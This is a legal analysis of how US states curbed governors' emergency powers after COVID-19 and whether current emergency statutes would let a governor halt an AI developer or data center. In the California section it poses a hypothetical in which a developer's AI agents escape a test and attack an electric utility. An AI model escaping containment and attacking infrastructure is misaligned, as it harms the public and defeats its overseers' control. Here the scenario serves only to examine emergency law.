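### Pennsylvania amends its constitution

Pennsylvania's Republican legislature passed about a dozen bills in 2020 to weaken Democratic Governor Tom Wolf's orders, and Wolf vetoed every bill. The legislature also passed a resolution ending the emergency, but the state supreme court held in July that Wolf could veto that too, so legislators needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end an emergency over his veto. The House could impeach the governor with a simple majority, according to Reason, though the Senate would need a supermajority to convict.

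Wolf kept using his emergency powers. On the Monday before Thanksgiving he ordered bars and restaurants to close that Wednesday night, and in December he banned indoor dining for about three weeks. The owners of a brewery in Bethlehem had just spent more than $10,000 on a heated patio. Hundreds of businesses defied the orders, and the state fined some of them and threatened their licenses.

The legislature got around the veto by proposing constitutional amendments, which don't need the governor's approval. An amendment goes to the voters after the legislature passes the same text in two consecutive sessions. Legislators passed two amendments in 2020 and again in early 2021, then put them on the ballot for May 18. One limits a disaster declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The other lets the legislature end a declaration without the governor's signature.

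Both passed by about 52% to 48%. The legislature soon used its new power to end Wolf's COVID-19 emergency, which he had renewed every 90 days since March 2020.

Schwab, the state's former general counsel, considers this an abuse of the amendment process. The vote took place in a municipal primary with a turnout of about 22% of registered voters. Legislators had also packaged the two amendments with a popular one on racial equality, although voters decided each separately.

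Low turnout makes the result a weak sign of what most Pennsylvanians wanted, but opponents of the amendments had the same chance to vote. The change will also be hard to undo, because restoring the governor's old powers would require two more legislative votes and another referendum, while an ordinary statute could be repealed by another legislature.

### Kentucky's 30-day limit

In November 2020 the Kentucky Supreme Court upheld the COVID-19 orders of Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, but noted that the legislature could take back the powers it had given him. The Republican legislature did so as soon as it met. Three bills became law on February 2, 2021, over Beshear's vetoes:

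- Senate Bill 1 ended the governor's emergency orders after 30 days unless the legislature extended them. It also required the attorney general's approval before the governor could suspend a statute.
- House Bill 1 let businesses and schools ignore state emergency rules if they followed CDC guidelines, as Louisville Public Media (2021) reported.
- Senate Bill 2 gave legislative committees more oversight of emergency regulations.

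The package also barred governors from reissuing a "substantially similar" declaration for 90 days, according to Reason. This closed the loophole that the governors of Michigan and Wisconsin had tried to use.

Beshear sued, and a county judge temporarily blocked much of the package in March. Legislators responded with a resolution that extended many of the governor's orders for 30 to 90 days and ended the rest. The judge blocked the resolution too. On August 21 the Kentucky Supreme Court unanimously ordered the judge to lift the injunction.

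In *Cameron v. Beshear*, Justice VanMeter (2021) reasoned that Kentucky's legislature can reduce the governor's emergency power because that power comes from statutes. The state constitution lists what a governor may do, such as pardon criminals and command the militia, but the list does not include a general emergency power. VanMeter quoted a US Supreme Court justice who wrote, in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, that "the emergency did not create power".

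Beshear objected to needing the attorney general's consent to suspend laws, because the constitution gives the governor "supreme executive power". VanMeter replied that the state's bill of rights gives the power to suspend laws to the legislature, which may therefore delegate it to the governor alone or to the governor and the attorney general together.

Beshear's best argument was that only a governor can call Kentucky's legislature into special session, yet the new law would make him call one every 30 days or lose his emergency powers. VanMeter was skeptical, because governors had called 52 special sessions since 1942 and nothing prevented Beshear and the legislature from agreeing on a longer extension. But the court declined to decide whether the 30-day limit was constitutional, because the parties had not argued the point thoroughly enough.

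*Cameron* is strong authority that a legislature may take back emergency powers, but it doesn't settle whether a short deadline is valid when only the governor can reconvene the legislature. Beshear called a special session that September, in which legislators extended the state of emergency into January and ended the statewide mask requirement in schools.

### New York's temporary grant

New York's Democratic legislature gave its governor more power and later took it back. The state's emergency law had long let a governor suspend statutes but not impose new duties. In early March 2020, legislators also let Governor Andrew Cuomo, a fellow Democrat, issue any directive necessary to cope with a disaster, including an epidemic. The new power would expire on April 30, 2021. Cuomo used it to order non-essential businesses to keep their workers at home.

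By early 2021 Cuomo faced accusations of sexual harassment and of hiding the number of nursing-home residents who had died of COVID-19. In March the legislature revoked his power to issue new directives, about eight weeks before it would have expired. He could still renew or modify existing directives for 30 days at a time after notifying legislators.

New York therefore differs from the states that permanently reduced older powers, since the repeal returned its governor's powers roughly to what they were before the pandemic. New York also shows a simple way to handle an unfamiliar danger, which is to give the governor broad authority for about a year and let legislators reconsider sooner if they lose confidence in how the governor uses it.

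### Michigan repeals a law the court had struck down

A campaign called Unlock Michigan had been collecting signatures to repeal the state's 1945 emergency act when the Michigan Supreme Court ruled the act unconstitutional in October 2020. The organizers continued anyway. Under Michigan's constitution, the legislature can adopt a citizens' petition by majority vote, and the governor cannot veto it. The Republican-controlled legislature adopted the Unlock Michigan petition in July 2021, so the question never reached the ballot.

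The repeal had no immediate effect on Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who had already lost the power, but it mattered for her successors. The court had struck the act down by a single vote, and different justices might have overruled that decision and revived the act. A governor who wants the power back now has to persuade the legislature to pass a new law.

### Indiana's legislature goes too far

In Indiana, only the governor could call a special session, so legislators could not meet to change an emergency order between regular sessions. In April 2021 the Republican legislature passed a law to let itself convene, overriding the veto of Governor Eric Holcomb, also a Republican.

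The law would have let the Legislative Council, made up of eight members from each chamber, call an "emergency session" without a vote of the full legislature. Once the governor declared a statewide emergency, the council could call the session by adopting a resolution that legislative action was necessary. Holcomb sued. The state's attorney general tried to stop him from hiring his own lawyers, and a trial judge upheld the law.

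The Indiana Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2022. The state constitution requires the length and frequency of legislative sessions to be "fixed by law". In *Holcomb v. Bray*, Rush (2022) explains that the whole legislature must therefore set each session in a bill, which it can pass only while it is meeting, so a resolution by sixteen members doesn't qualify. The law also violated the separation of powers, because the constitution lets only the governor summon the legislature when it is out of session.

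Chief Justice Rush stressed that the court was not judging whether emergency sessions were a good idea. Legislators could still schedule more sessions in advance by passing an ordinary law, or ask voters to amend the constitution. They had never used the emergency-session power that the court struck down, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Indiana court strikes down emergency law fought by governor*.

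Idaho voters amended the state constitution in November 2022 to let legislators call themselves into session if 60% of each chamber asks in writing. Voters in Arkansas and Kentucky rejected similar amendments that year. This left Kentucky in an awkward position, because emergency orders there lapse after 30 days and only the governor can call the legislature back to extend them.

### Were the limits wise?

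Schwab thinks most of these cutbacks were a mistake. Schwab accepts that governors can overreach, and sometimes did during the pandemic, but distinguishes rules that make a governor explain and justify decisions from "structural disablements" that stop the governor from acting. By this standard, a duty to report to legislators is useful and an automatic 21-day cutoff is dangerous.

Schwab's practical argument is that legislatures may be too slow to extend an emergency declaration. Forty states have part-time legislatures, whose members have other jobs. Schwab imagines a Montana wildfire that is only 40% contained when the governor's 21-day declaration is about to expire and legislators can't assemble a quorum. If the declaration lapses, the state could lose its authority to coordinate the response and jeopardize its federal disaster aid.

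Supporters reply that most of the limits leave governors free to act in those first weeks. They argue that later decisions about which businesses may open are ordinary policy choices. Dew and Murray (2021) argue in *State legislatures should be reining in emergency powers* that legislatures have "the ultimate responsibility for determining public policy", even in an emergency. Dew worked at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which drafted model bills on the subject.

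The magazine Reason quotes Meryl Justin Chertoff of Georgetown Law School, who compared a long emergency to an illness that turns from acute to chronic. It also quotes another supporter, Josh Crawford of a Kentucky think tank, who said that the failure of New Orleans's levees during Hurricane Katrina was an emergency, but rebuilding the city was a matter for normal government.

Schwab answers part of this well. A deadline has the same weakness that Weiss found in the older laws, because legislators must keep or end the entire emergency. It also lets them end the emergency by doing nothing. Legislators who dislike one closure order might let a whole disaster declaration lapse, or threaten to.

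Some supporters of limits share this concern. Dew, Murray and Postell want legislatures to be able to cancel one order while leaving the emergency in place. Postell would also make old emergency statutes expire so that legislators have to reconsider them. Schwab would allow votes on individual orders too, but would let the governor veto the result wherever the state constitution requires it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about that veto and what should happen if the legislature doesn't vote.

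Schwab also argues that many of the limits are unconstitutional. Legislatures normally make law by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the governor, but Ohio let a committee of legislators rescind emergency orders without either step. Schwab calls this a legislative veto. State courts have struck down such vetoes almost every time they have been challenged, most recently in Wisconsin in 2025, but they remain common. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes* identifies 24 states where legislators can veto agency rules this way.

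This objection is strong against Ohio's committee but weak against a simple deadline. Michigan's justices rejected it when they upheld their state's 28-day limit. It also fails against Pennsylvania's rules, because voters put them in the state constitution. Schwab responds that a deadline can still be unconstitutional if it leaves a governor unable to protect the public. *Cameron* weighs against that argument, at least in Kentucky, because it treats emergency power as delegated by the legislature.

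The two sides also disagree about which branch better represents the public. Governors win statewide elections, while legislators often draw districts that favor their own party. Schwab notes that Democratic candidates for Pennsylvania's legislature won 54% of the vote in 2018 but only 46% of the seats. In Wisconsin they won 54% of the vote but 36% of Assembly seats. Republican legislatures like these then tried to weaken Democratic governors.

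That criticism is fair for those states, but it doesn't explain the whole movement. Republican legislators also limited the powers of Republican governors in Idaho, Indiana and Ohio, and Democratic legislators in New York limited those of Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat. Pennsylvania's voters approved its amendments statewide, so legislative district lines didn't affect the result. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, told legislators considering limits that emergency powers belonged to the legislature.

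Neither side has much evidence about results. In 2021 two public-health associations predicted "preventable tragedies", but Schwab uses imagined disasters as examples of harm and leaves it to future research to test whether the limits have slowed emergency responses. Reason points out that Pennsylvania and Michigan forced unusually many businesses to close and still had more deaths per person than the national average. That comparison is weak evidence, because states differed in their residents' ages and in when the virus arrived.

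Some evidence suggests that legislatures can keep an emergency declaration in force when they want to. Connecticut's legislature voted six times to extend Governor Ned Lamont's pandemic powers, and Kentucky's extended Governor Andy Beshear's emergency while rejecting some of his rules. Both governors had time to consult legislators first, but consultation would be harder in a disaster that damaged the capitol or cut off communications.

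Schwab's main alternative is to have the legislature meet automatically once an emergency has lasted 30 or 60 days, but to let the governor's powers continue if legislators fail to act. This would fix Indiana's problem, and Kentucky's too if the emergency no longer lapsed by default. But it would restore the advantage governors used to have when the legislature was divided, which the reformers most wanted to remove.

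In 2023, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model state laws, attempted a compromise for public-health emergencies. Its model act sets time limits and requires governors to base declarations on evidence. Schwab thinks it would hamper governors, while conservative legislators in eleven states pledged to oppose it. No legislature has taken it up.

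## Would today's emergency statutes let a governor halt an AI company or data center?

California's governor could probably halt an AI system that was already causing serious harm across several counties. Virginia's governor probably could too, for up to 45 days. Texas's governor could more easily close a data center than stop a company from running its model elsewhere. New York's governor could declare the emergency but could not order a private company to do anything about it. In all four states, a governor's legal authority would be weaker if the harm had not yet happened.

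Most frontier developers are in California, and many of the country's large data centers are in Virginia and Texas. New York matters less to the industry, but it shows how little a governor can do once the legislature takes back the power to issue orders.

### Attacks under way and harms only feared

Legislators in all four states have included computer attacks in their definitions of an emergency. California's *Government Code section 8558* lists "cyberterrorism", and Virginia's *Emergency Services and Disaster Law* covers "cyber incidents". The *Emergency Management* chapter of the Texas Government Code uses the term "cybersecurity event", and New York Executive Law's *Natural and man-made disasters; policy; definitions* (2021) uses "cyber event". *Examples of States that Expressly Include and Define Cyber Incidents* (Greenberg, 2022) lists other states with similar wording, including Utah.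 The legislators were presumably thinking of human hackers, but only California's term suggests that the attacker must have a terrorist's motive.

A governor can more easily justify a halt when an attack or outage is under way, because there is damage to point to. When the harm is still only feared, the statute's wording matters more. Texas's statute covers the "imminent threat" of a disaster, and New York's covers an "imminent, impending or urgent threat". A developer could argue that a disaster that might follow a model's release next year is neither imminent nor urgent.

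Virginia has the broadest definition of a cyber incident, which includes a weakness in a computer system that "could be exploited by a threat source", even if nobody has exploited it. Almost every network has such weaknesses, so the practical limit is a separate requirement that the threat be severe enough to warrant help from the state. A developer's poor security around a dangerous model might meet both conditions before anything went wrong.

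### The four statutes compared

| State | Power over a private company | Time limit | Who can end it early | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | All of the state's police power | None | Governor, or both houses by resolution | $1,000 and six months in jail |
| Virginia | Orders the governor judges necessary, including control of services and premises | 45 days; no similar order unless the legislature acts | Governor, or legislators by passing a law | $2,500 and 12 months in jail, if the order makes disobedience a crime |
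| Texas | Control of premises; commandeering, with payment | 30 days, renewable by the governor | Governor, or legislators by passing a law | $1,000 and 180 days in jail |
| New York | None for the governor; mayors and county executives can restrict buildings | Six months for the emergency and five days for local orders, both renewable | Governor or local executive, or both houses by resolution | Three months in jail, for violating a local order |

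The second step is easier for California's governor than for the other three. The legislature gave the governor the whole police power for the length of the emergency, so the governor does not need to find a clause about buildings, networks or computing. The other governors must find such a clause or rely on more general language.

### Virginia

Virginia's governor may issue any orders the governor judges necessary to accomplish the purposes of the emergency law. Those purposes include providing emergency services, which the law defines to include preventing and repairing injury and damage. An order to halt an AI system that was attacking hospitals would fit that description.

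The law also gives examples of what the governor may do. One is to "control, restrict, allocate or regulate" the use and sale of goods, services and resources. Computing power is a service in the ordinary sense, since companies rent it by the hour. But a data center's owner could argue that legislators had rationing in mind, because the clause lists food, fuel and clothing first and refers to measures taken "under any state or federal emergency services programs". Another example is control over "the occupancy of premises" in an emergency area. Pennsylvania's governor used the same kind of clause to close workplaces in 2020. The examples are not exhaustive, so a court could uphold a halt order under the governor's general power even if neither example fit.

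Virginia's law restricts how long an emergency order lasts more tightly than what it can do. An order lapses after 45 days, and the governor may not issue "the same or a similar" order for the same emergency unless the General Assembly acts on the first one within that time. The law does not define what action is enough. The legislature usually meets only from January until late winter or early spring, so an order issued in May would probably expire unless legislators returned for a special session, which the governor can call. The governor must also immediately send every legislator a copy of each order.

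Disobeying the order is a Class 1 misdemeanor, Virginia's most serious kind, but only if the governor declares this in the order. Without that declaration, the governor would have to ask a judge to enforce the order.

In 2022, Virginia extended the protections of its quarantine law to emergency orders that close businesses for more than seven days because of a contagious disease. These protections do not apply in other emergencies, so the owner of a halted data center would have fewer procedural rights under state law than the owner of a bookstore closed during an epidemic.

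### Texas

The Texas Disaster Act dates from 1975, and legislators added cybersecurity events to the disasters it covers in 2019. The governor's orders have the force of law, but the act has nothing as broad as California's grant of police power. Its closest equivalent is the governor's power over "the occupancy of premises" in a disaster area.

That wording applies more easily to a building than to a company. A governor could designate the county around a data center as a disaster area and order everyone out of the building. The owner could argue that only people occupy premises, so the order doesn't cover the servers, which might keep running for some time with nobody inside. An order for a developer in Austin to stop running a model on servers in Oregon would have even less to do with occupancy.

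But Texas judges may not read the clause so narrowly. In *Abbott v. Harris County* (2023), the Texas Supreme Court upheld Governor Greg Abbott's ban on local mask mandates partly because of the governor's power over the occupancy of premises. If that power covers what people must wear inside a building, it could also cover how they use the equipment there.

A different section gives the data center's owner a better argument. Since 2011 the governor has been able to order a state agency to disconnect a computer network from the internet when the network faces a "substantial external threat". The power covers only networks used by state agencies and certain other bodies that get their network security from the state. The owner could argue that legislators considered when a governor should be able to cut off computers and chose not to include private ones. The state could respond that the section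 deals with a service the state provides and was not meant to limit the governor's other powers. Both readings are reasonable, but a judge who doubted the order would find the first one useful.

Commandeering would avoid this problem. Texas lets the governor take or use any private property if doing so is necessary to cope with a disaster. State officers could take control of the data center and switch it off themselves, but the state would have to compensate the owner.

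A Texas emergency lasts 30 days, and the governor can renew it any number of times. The legislature can end it at any time, but only "by law", which means passing a bill that the governor could veto. The legislature also meets in regular session for only 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call a special session. So although Texas's governor has narrower powers than California's, Texas legislators would find it harder than California's to end an emergency. Under Abbott's 2020 orders, violators faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to 180 days in jail.

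Virginia and Texas both say that their emergency laws do not authorize interference with the "dissemination of news or comment on public affairs". The operator of a data center that hosted a newspaper's website could invoke this clause against a shutdown order, and a company whose chatbot answered questions about politics might try to. The chatbot company's argument would be weak if the order had nothing to do with what the chatbot said. The clause would still give the governor a reason to let news sites keep running.

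### New York

New York's definition of a disaster is as broad as any of the four, and a governor can declare an emergency before the harm occurs. In November 2022, Governor Kathy Hochul declared one for several western counties because a severe snowstorm was approaching (Gougeon, 2023, *Exploring the Emergency Powers of the Governor in New York State*). Hochul also declared emergencies over conditions at the Rikers Island jail.

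A declaration gives the governor two main powers, which are to send state agencies to help and, under New York Executive Law's *Suspension of other laws* (2021), to suspend for up to 30 days at a time any laws that would hinder the response. Neither lets the governor give orders to a private company. Governor Andrew Cuomo could do that in 2020 only because legislators had temporarily added the power to the statute. When they revoked it, they declared the governor's older powers adequate in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2021). They also gave themselves the power to end any state emergency by concurrent resolution.

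Under the suspension section, an order may include the "alteration or modification" of a law's requirements. In theory, a governor could alter a law that already regulates AI companies or data centers to make it require them to stop. But the order must depart from the existing law as little as possible, and turning a reporting duty into a shutdown would be a very large change. Gougeon found that several New York courts had read suspension orders narrowly because of this limit.

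In New York, the power to close buildings belongs to local officials. New York Executive Law's *Local state of emergency; local emergency orders by chief executive* lets a mayor or county executive who has declared a local emergency create zones where they prohibit or regulate the "occupancy and use of buildings". Because it covers "use", this power fits a data center better than the Texas clause does. Each order lasts five days, but the official can renew it while the local emergency continues. Knowingly violating an order is a Class B misdemeanor, which carries up to three months in jail.

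A governor who wanted to halt a data center in upstate New York would therefore have to persuade a local official, who might be reluctant to close a large taxpayer. Under New York Executive Law's *State declaration of disaster emergency*, the governor can direct local officials to use these powers after a radiological accident, but the section gives no similar authority for a cyber event. Legislators could extend that authority to AI with a short amendment. They could also restore the broad power they gave Cuomo in March 2020, which they approved within days.

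### A California case with an attack under way

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, often by using other computers. Suppose a San Francisco developer tells the state that its agents have escaped from a test and are attacking an electric utility in the Central Valley. Parts of several counties have lost power. The developer has ended the test but isn't sure it has found every copy of the agents. It wants to keep selling access to the model behind them, but the governor orders it to stop running the model altogether.

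The governor must begin with section 8558, which defines an emergency. The causes it lists are only examples, and the list ends with "other conditions". The developer would therefore gain little by objecting, perhaps correctly, that software that has gone wrong has no political aim and so isn't cyberterrorism. Losing power across several counties puts people in extreme peril whatever the cause.

The developer's better objection at this stage is that the conditions do not meet the section's second requirement, which is that they need the combined forces of a wider region. The developer could argue that the region's police and firefighters are not needed if its own engineers can end the attack by turning off some servers. The governor could answer that they are already needed for hospitals without power and streets without traffic lights. The governor could also rely on the section's separate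 test for energy shortages.

Next the governor issues a proclamation under section 8625. The proclamation must designate an area, and the police power in section 8627 applies only "within the area designated". The blackout is in the Central Valley, but the developer's offices are in San Francisco, and its servers may be in other states. The governor could cover the offices by proclaiming a statewide emergency, since agents loose on the internet could attack another utility next. The developer would still object that computers in Texas are outside the area. The governor could reply that the order is addressed to people in San Francisco, who can stop the model from there. That reply seems right as a reading of the California statute, although controlling out-of-state servers also raises questions of federal law.

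The halt order would rest on section 8627 and would have to serve the Act's purposes, which California sets out in section 8550. They include reducing the effects of "manmade" emergencies, so an AI accident qualifies. The developer could bring a nondelegation challenge, but it would have to overcome two appeal court rulings. The state Supreme Court refused to review the first of them in August 2021. It also refused a request to depublish the ruling, which would have stopped lawyers from citing it as precedent (At the Lectern, *Supreme Court won't hear challenge to Governor's emergency powers*, 2021). Trial judges therefore remain bound by the ruling, although the refusal to hear the case does not mean that the justices agree with the result.

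The developer might also point to SB 53, a California law specifically about dangerous AI models, in which legislators chose to require safety plans and incident reports without giving any official the power to shut a model down. The governor would answer that SB 53 governs ordinary times and doesn't repeal any of the emergency statute. A court would probably accept this, because California's detailed restaurant laws didn't stop the governor from closing restaurants in 2020.

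The developer's strongest objection is that the order is too broad. Only the escaped agents are attacking anything, but the order cuts off every customer, including hospitals and software companies that use the same model safely. This objection is hard to make under the statute, because section 8627 lets the governor use the power "to the extent he deems necessary". It would be stronger as part of a constitutional claim. The outcome may depend on whether the escaped agents still rely on the developer's servers to run the model. If they do, and the developer can't tell their requests from those of ordinary customers, stopping the model is a sensible way to stop the attack. If the agents have copied the model onto other computers, a halt order against the developer would not stop them. The governor could reduce the risk of losing in court by asking the developer's engineers where the agents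 are running the model, and by exempting customers whose identity the developer could confirm.

If the developer refused to comply, prosecutors could charge it under section 8665. The section covers only a "lawful order", so the developer could argue in its defense that the governor had no authority to issue the order. Few executives would want to risk a criminal trial on that argument, but the state would more likely ask a judge for an injunction than prosecute. Section 8572 also lets the governor commandeer "personnel" as well as property, so the state could require the developer's engineers to help with the shutdown and pay them for their work. If the servers were in California, the governor could also order the local utility to cut their power, though backup generators might keep them running.

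Finally, section 8629 requires the governor to end the emergency as soon as conditions warrant. Once power was restored and the agents were gone, the developer could argue that the order had to end too, even if the governor wanted to keep the model offline until somebody understood how the agents had escaped. California governors have let many emergencies run for years after the danger passed. Few of the people affected had a strong reason to sue, but this developer would have one for as long as the order kept its model offline.

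The governor would probably win a court challenge in the first week. The developer's chances would improve as the visible damage faded, particularly if the order still covered every customer.

### The same developer, with no harm yet

Now suppose nothing has escaped and the power is on. The developer is a month into training a new model, and an outside testing group reports that an early version can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer disputes the result and says it will add safeguards before anyone can use the model. The governor orders the developer to stop training.

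Section 8625 requires the governor to find that the conditions described in section 8558 "exist". Neither section says that a merely likely peril is enough. The word "likely" appears in both, but in section 8558 it refers to whether the conditions will overwhelm local government, and in section 8625 it refers to which places they will affect.

The governor could answer that "peril" means danger rather than damage, so people living below a cracked dam are in peril while the dam still stands. The list of causes in section 8558 also includes a governor's warning of an earthquake or volcanic prediction, which shows that legislators were willing to treat a forecast as an emergency. But the developer could reply that legislators would not have needed to name earthquake and volcanic predictions if every credible prediction already counted.

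Past practice partly supports the governor. In December 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom proclaimed an emergency over bird flu after it spread through California's dairy herds, although nobody had found it spreading between people. Hochul's snowstorm declaration also came before the snow. In both cases the hazard was physically present and had a long record of harming people, whereas the danger from a half-trained model is inferred from test results, and experts might disagree about it. Newsom and Hochul also used their declarations to prepare the state's response, so nobody had much reason to challenge them.

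The developer's best objection would be that there is time to pass a law. If the model won't be available to the public for six months, California's full-time legislature could act before then. It can pass an urgency bill by a two-thirds vote, and such a bill takes effect immediately. The governor would have to show why the danger exists during training, for example because somebody might steal the unfinished model or because the developer's own staff might be using it without adequate controls.

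Duration would also be a problem. Unlike a flood, a model's dangerous knowledge would still be there in a year, so the condition for ending the emergency might never be met. An open-ended order would look like a permanent ban on a type of AI, imposed without a vote. A judge worried about that could avoid the constitutional issue by finding that the governor hadn't shown an existing peril.

The governor would probably lose if the only evidence was one disputed test and the order had no end date. A two-week pause that let a second group of experts repeat the test would have a better chance. The chance would be better still if the developer was about to release the model, or if investigators had found thieves inside the developer's network. In Virginia, the governor might not need evidence of a break-in, because an unexploited security weakness can count as a cyber incident. But that rule concerns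 weak security, and would not clearly cover a well-guarded model that was dangerous because of the knowledge it contained.

### What governors have ordered after cyberattacks

Governors have declared emergencies over computer attacks since at least 2018. Their orders were mostly about getting help to the victims.

In February 2018 ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, spread through the Colorado Department of Transportation. The department took about 2,000 computers offline. Governor John Hickenlooper declared a disaster emergency on March 1 and brought in the National Guard and state emergency managers to help restore the systems. This was probably the first statewide emergency a governor had declared over a cyberattack. In July 2019 Governor John Bel Edwards of Louisiana declared an emergency after ransomware hit several school districts. His declaration let state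 police and National Guard specialists help the districts.

In May 2021, ransomware got into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, a private company, and Colonial shut down its pipeline, which supplied much of the East Coast's fuel. Governors of several southeastern states, including Virginia, declared emergencies. They relaxed limits on fuel trucks and warned sellers against price gouging, and Georgia suspended its gasoline tax. The governors used the declarations to deal with the fuel shortage and left decisions about the pipeline to Colonial and federal officials.

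When hackers attacked St. Paul, Minnesota, in July 2025, the city shut down its own networks, and Governor Tim Walz issued an emergency order sending the National Guard's cyber specialists.

In these cases the victims decided what to switch off, and they had good reason to do so. The attackers were criminals, often working from abroad, whom no governor could order to stop. If an AI developer's own agents were attacking a utility, a governor would have an identifiable company with offices in the state to give orders to. The precedent may therefore be missing more because governors have had no occasion to set one than because the law is in doubt. Its absence would still hurt a governor in court, because judges tend to be suspicious when an official finds a major new power in an old statute.

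### Montana's right to compute

Montana has made a halt order harder to defend. Under its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, government restrictions on people's ability to privately own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest.

This is close to strict scrutiny. To get that level of protection in most states, an AI company would have to persuade a judge that training or running a model is speech, but in Montana it could rely on the statute. The Act also protects computing as property, so it covers a data center that trains models as well as one that serves customers.

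The words "for lawful purposes" limit the Act. A model breaking into a utility's computers would not be serving a lawful purpose, although the developer could argue that its other customers' work was lawful. The Act also lists examples of compelling interests, such as preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances, possibly including noise, from a data center's physical equipment. The list is not exhaustive, and protecting people from a mass-casualty attack would surely qualify as a compelling interest.

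A governor would therefore have a reasonable case for stopping an attack under way, as long as the order went no further than necessary. The Act would be a much greater obstacle to halting the training run. A governor with only a disputed test result would struggle to show that a halt was demonstrably necessary, and the developer could suggest less restrictive steps, such as tightening security or delaying the model's release.

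It isn't clear how the Act fits with Montana's emergency statute. The governor might argue that the emergency statute is the more specific law during a disaster, and the company would argue that the Act is. In many states the governor can suspend some statutes in an emergency, but that power is often narrow. In Texas it covers statutes that set procedures for state business and the rules of state agencies. A governor with a similar clause could not use it to suspend a company's right to compute.

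Montana has few of the data centers that frontier developers use, so the Act's direct effect is small, but it could have more influence elsewhere. The conservative group ALEC adopted a model version for other states, and legislators in Ohio and New Hampshire have proposed their own. None of the four states compared here has passed such a law. If Texas or Virginia did, it would protect many more data centers than Montana's does. However, legislators can amend an ordinary statute in the next session, and they might do so quickly if an AI disaster frightened them.

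### How federal courts now read emergency statutes

A developer challenging a halt order would also cite recent decisions in which the US Supreme Court refused to find sweeping powers in emergency laws. The most important is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Donald Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world. That 1977 law lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency, but no earlier president had used it to impose tariffs.

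The Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, and two other conservative justices relied partly on the major questions doctrine, finding that Congress had not clearly granted such a sweeping power. The three liberal justices reached the same result using only ordinary methods of reading a statute. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

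The Court had taken a similar approach in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). A federal law let the secretary of education "waive or modify" student-loan rules during a national emergency, and the Biden administration used it to try to cancel about $430 billion in debt. The Court ruled 6–3 that the power to modify rules allowed only modest changes. A New York governor who ordered a shutdown through the "alteration or modification" of an AI law would face almost the same argument.

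Neither ruling binds state courts on state law, and the comparison is imperfect. The tariff case involved the power to tax, which the US Constitution gives to Congress, while stopping a dangerous business is a traditional use of a state's police power. A short order against one company would also affect far fewer people than worldwide tariffs did.

If state judges adopted the reasoning anyway, it would weaken some governors' cases more than others. Texas's governor would have to rely on a few words about the occupancy of premises for the power to stop an AI model, much as Trump relied on the word "regulate" for the power to impose tariffs. Virginia's governor would have a stronger case, because the law there refers to controlling services and allows any necessary order. California's would have the strongest, because a judge could not easily say that "all police power" excludes closing a dangerous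 business.

But language that broad is open to the nondelegation argument that succeeded in Michigan. A developer in California would therefore argue less about what the statute means and more about whether the legislature had the right to pass it. Only the state Supreme Court could accept that argument without departing from precedent, and the governor's order would probably stay in force while the case moved up to that court.

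## What have states already done to stop or slow AI?

States have mostly used ordinary powers against AI companies. New York's governor paused environmental permits for large data centers, legislators in California and New York required frontier developers to report dangerous incidents, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI. These measures are slower or narrower than a halt order, though most would be easier to defend in court.

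### New York's Executive Order 62

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which created a permit moratorium for data centers. The moratorium temporarily stops approvals for new facilities but lets existing ones keep running. New York was the first state to impose one statewide, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

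The order covers data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 40,000 average American homes. The largest AI data centers need many times more. For covered projects, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside any application for a discretionary permit that it had not declared complete before July 14. Officials can use their own judgment about whether to grant these permits, which large data centers often need for backup generators or cooling water.

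Hochul's reasons concerned the electricity grid, water supplies and people living nearby. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centers to the state's grid, more than a third of the power New York uses on a hot summer day. *New York State E.O. 62*, ISOC LIVE's section-by-section summary of the order, lists no reasons involving what an AI model might do.

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes a study, including a public hearing, of how data centers affect the environment. The order has no fixed deadline, as Foley & Lardner point out, though Hochul expected the study to take about a year. Some lawyers, including Kosek and Lee (2026) in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, described the pause as a one-year moratorium.

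The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes that runs its own AI computing center. A university could therefore get a permit for a data center that trains AI models, while a company could not get one for an identical building. A company might also try to claim the research exemption, since developers often describe training new models as research. These exemptions make sense in an order about utility bills, but in an order meant to stop a dangerous training run, they would allow some of the activity the governor feared.

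The order lets data centers keep operating if they already have all their permits or are below 50 megawatts, the Rockland County Business Journal reported. Projects with complete applications can continue through the permit process. A project that needs only local approvals might avoid the pause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). An existing data center that wants to expand may have to wait, but it can keep training models with the equipment it has.

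### Did Hochul use her emergency powers?

Executive Order 62 does not appear to have been issued under New York's emergency statute. ISOC LIVE's summary mentions no disaster declaration, and the order runs until officials finish a study, whereas a suspension of state law under the statute expires after 30 days unless the governor renews it. The law firm DLA Piper calls the order an "immediate administrative action" in *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The order instructs state agencies, and a governor can usually direct their work without declaring an emergency.

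That ordinary power has limits too. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down an order by Governor Hugh Carey that required many state employees to disclose their finances. The court held that a governor may carry out policies the legislature has adopted but may not create new ones. A data center developer could argue that a statewide moratorium is a new policy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists the scope of executive authority among the legal questions the moratorium order raises.

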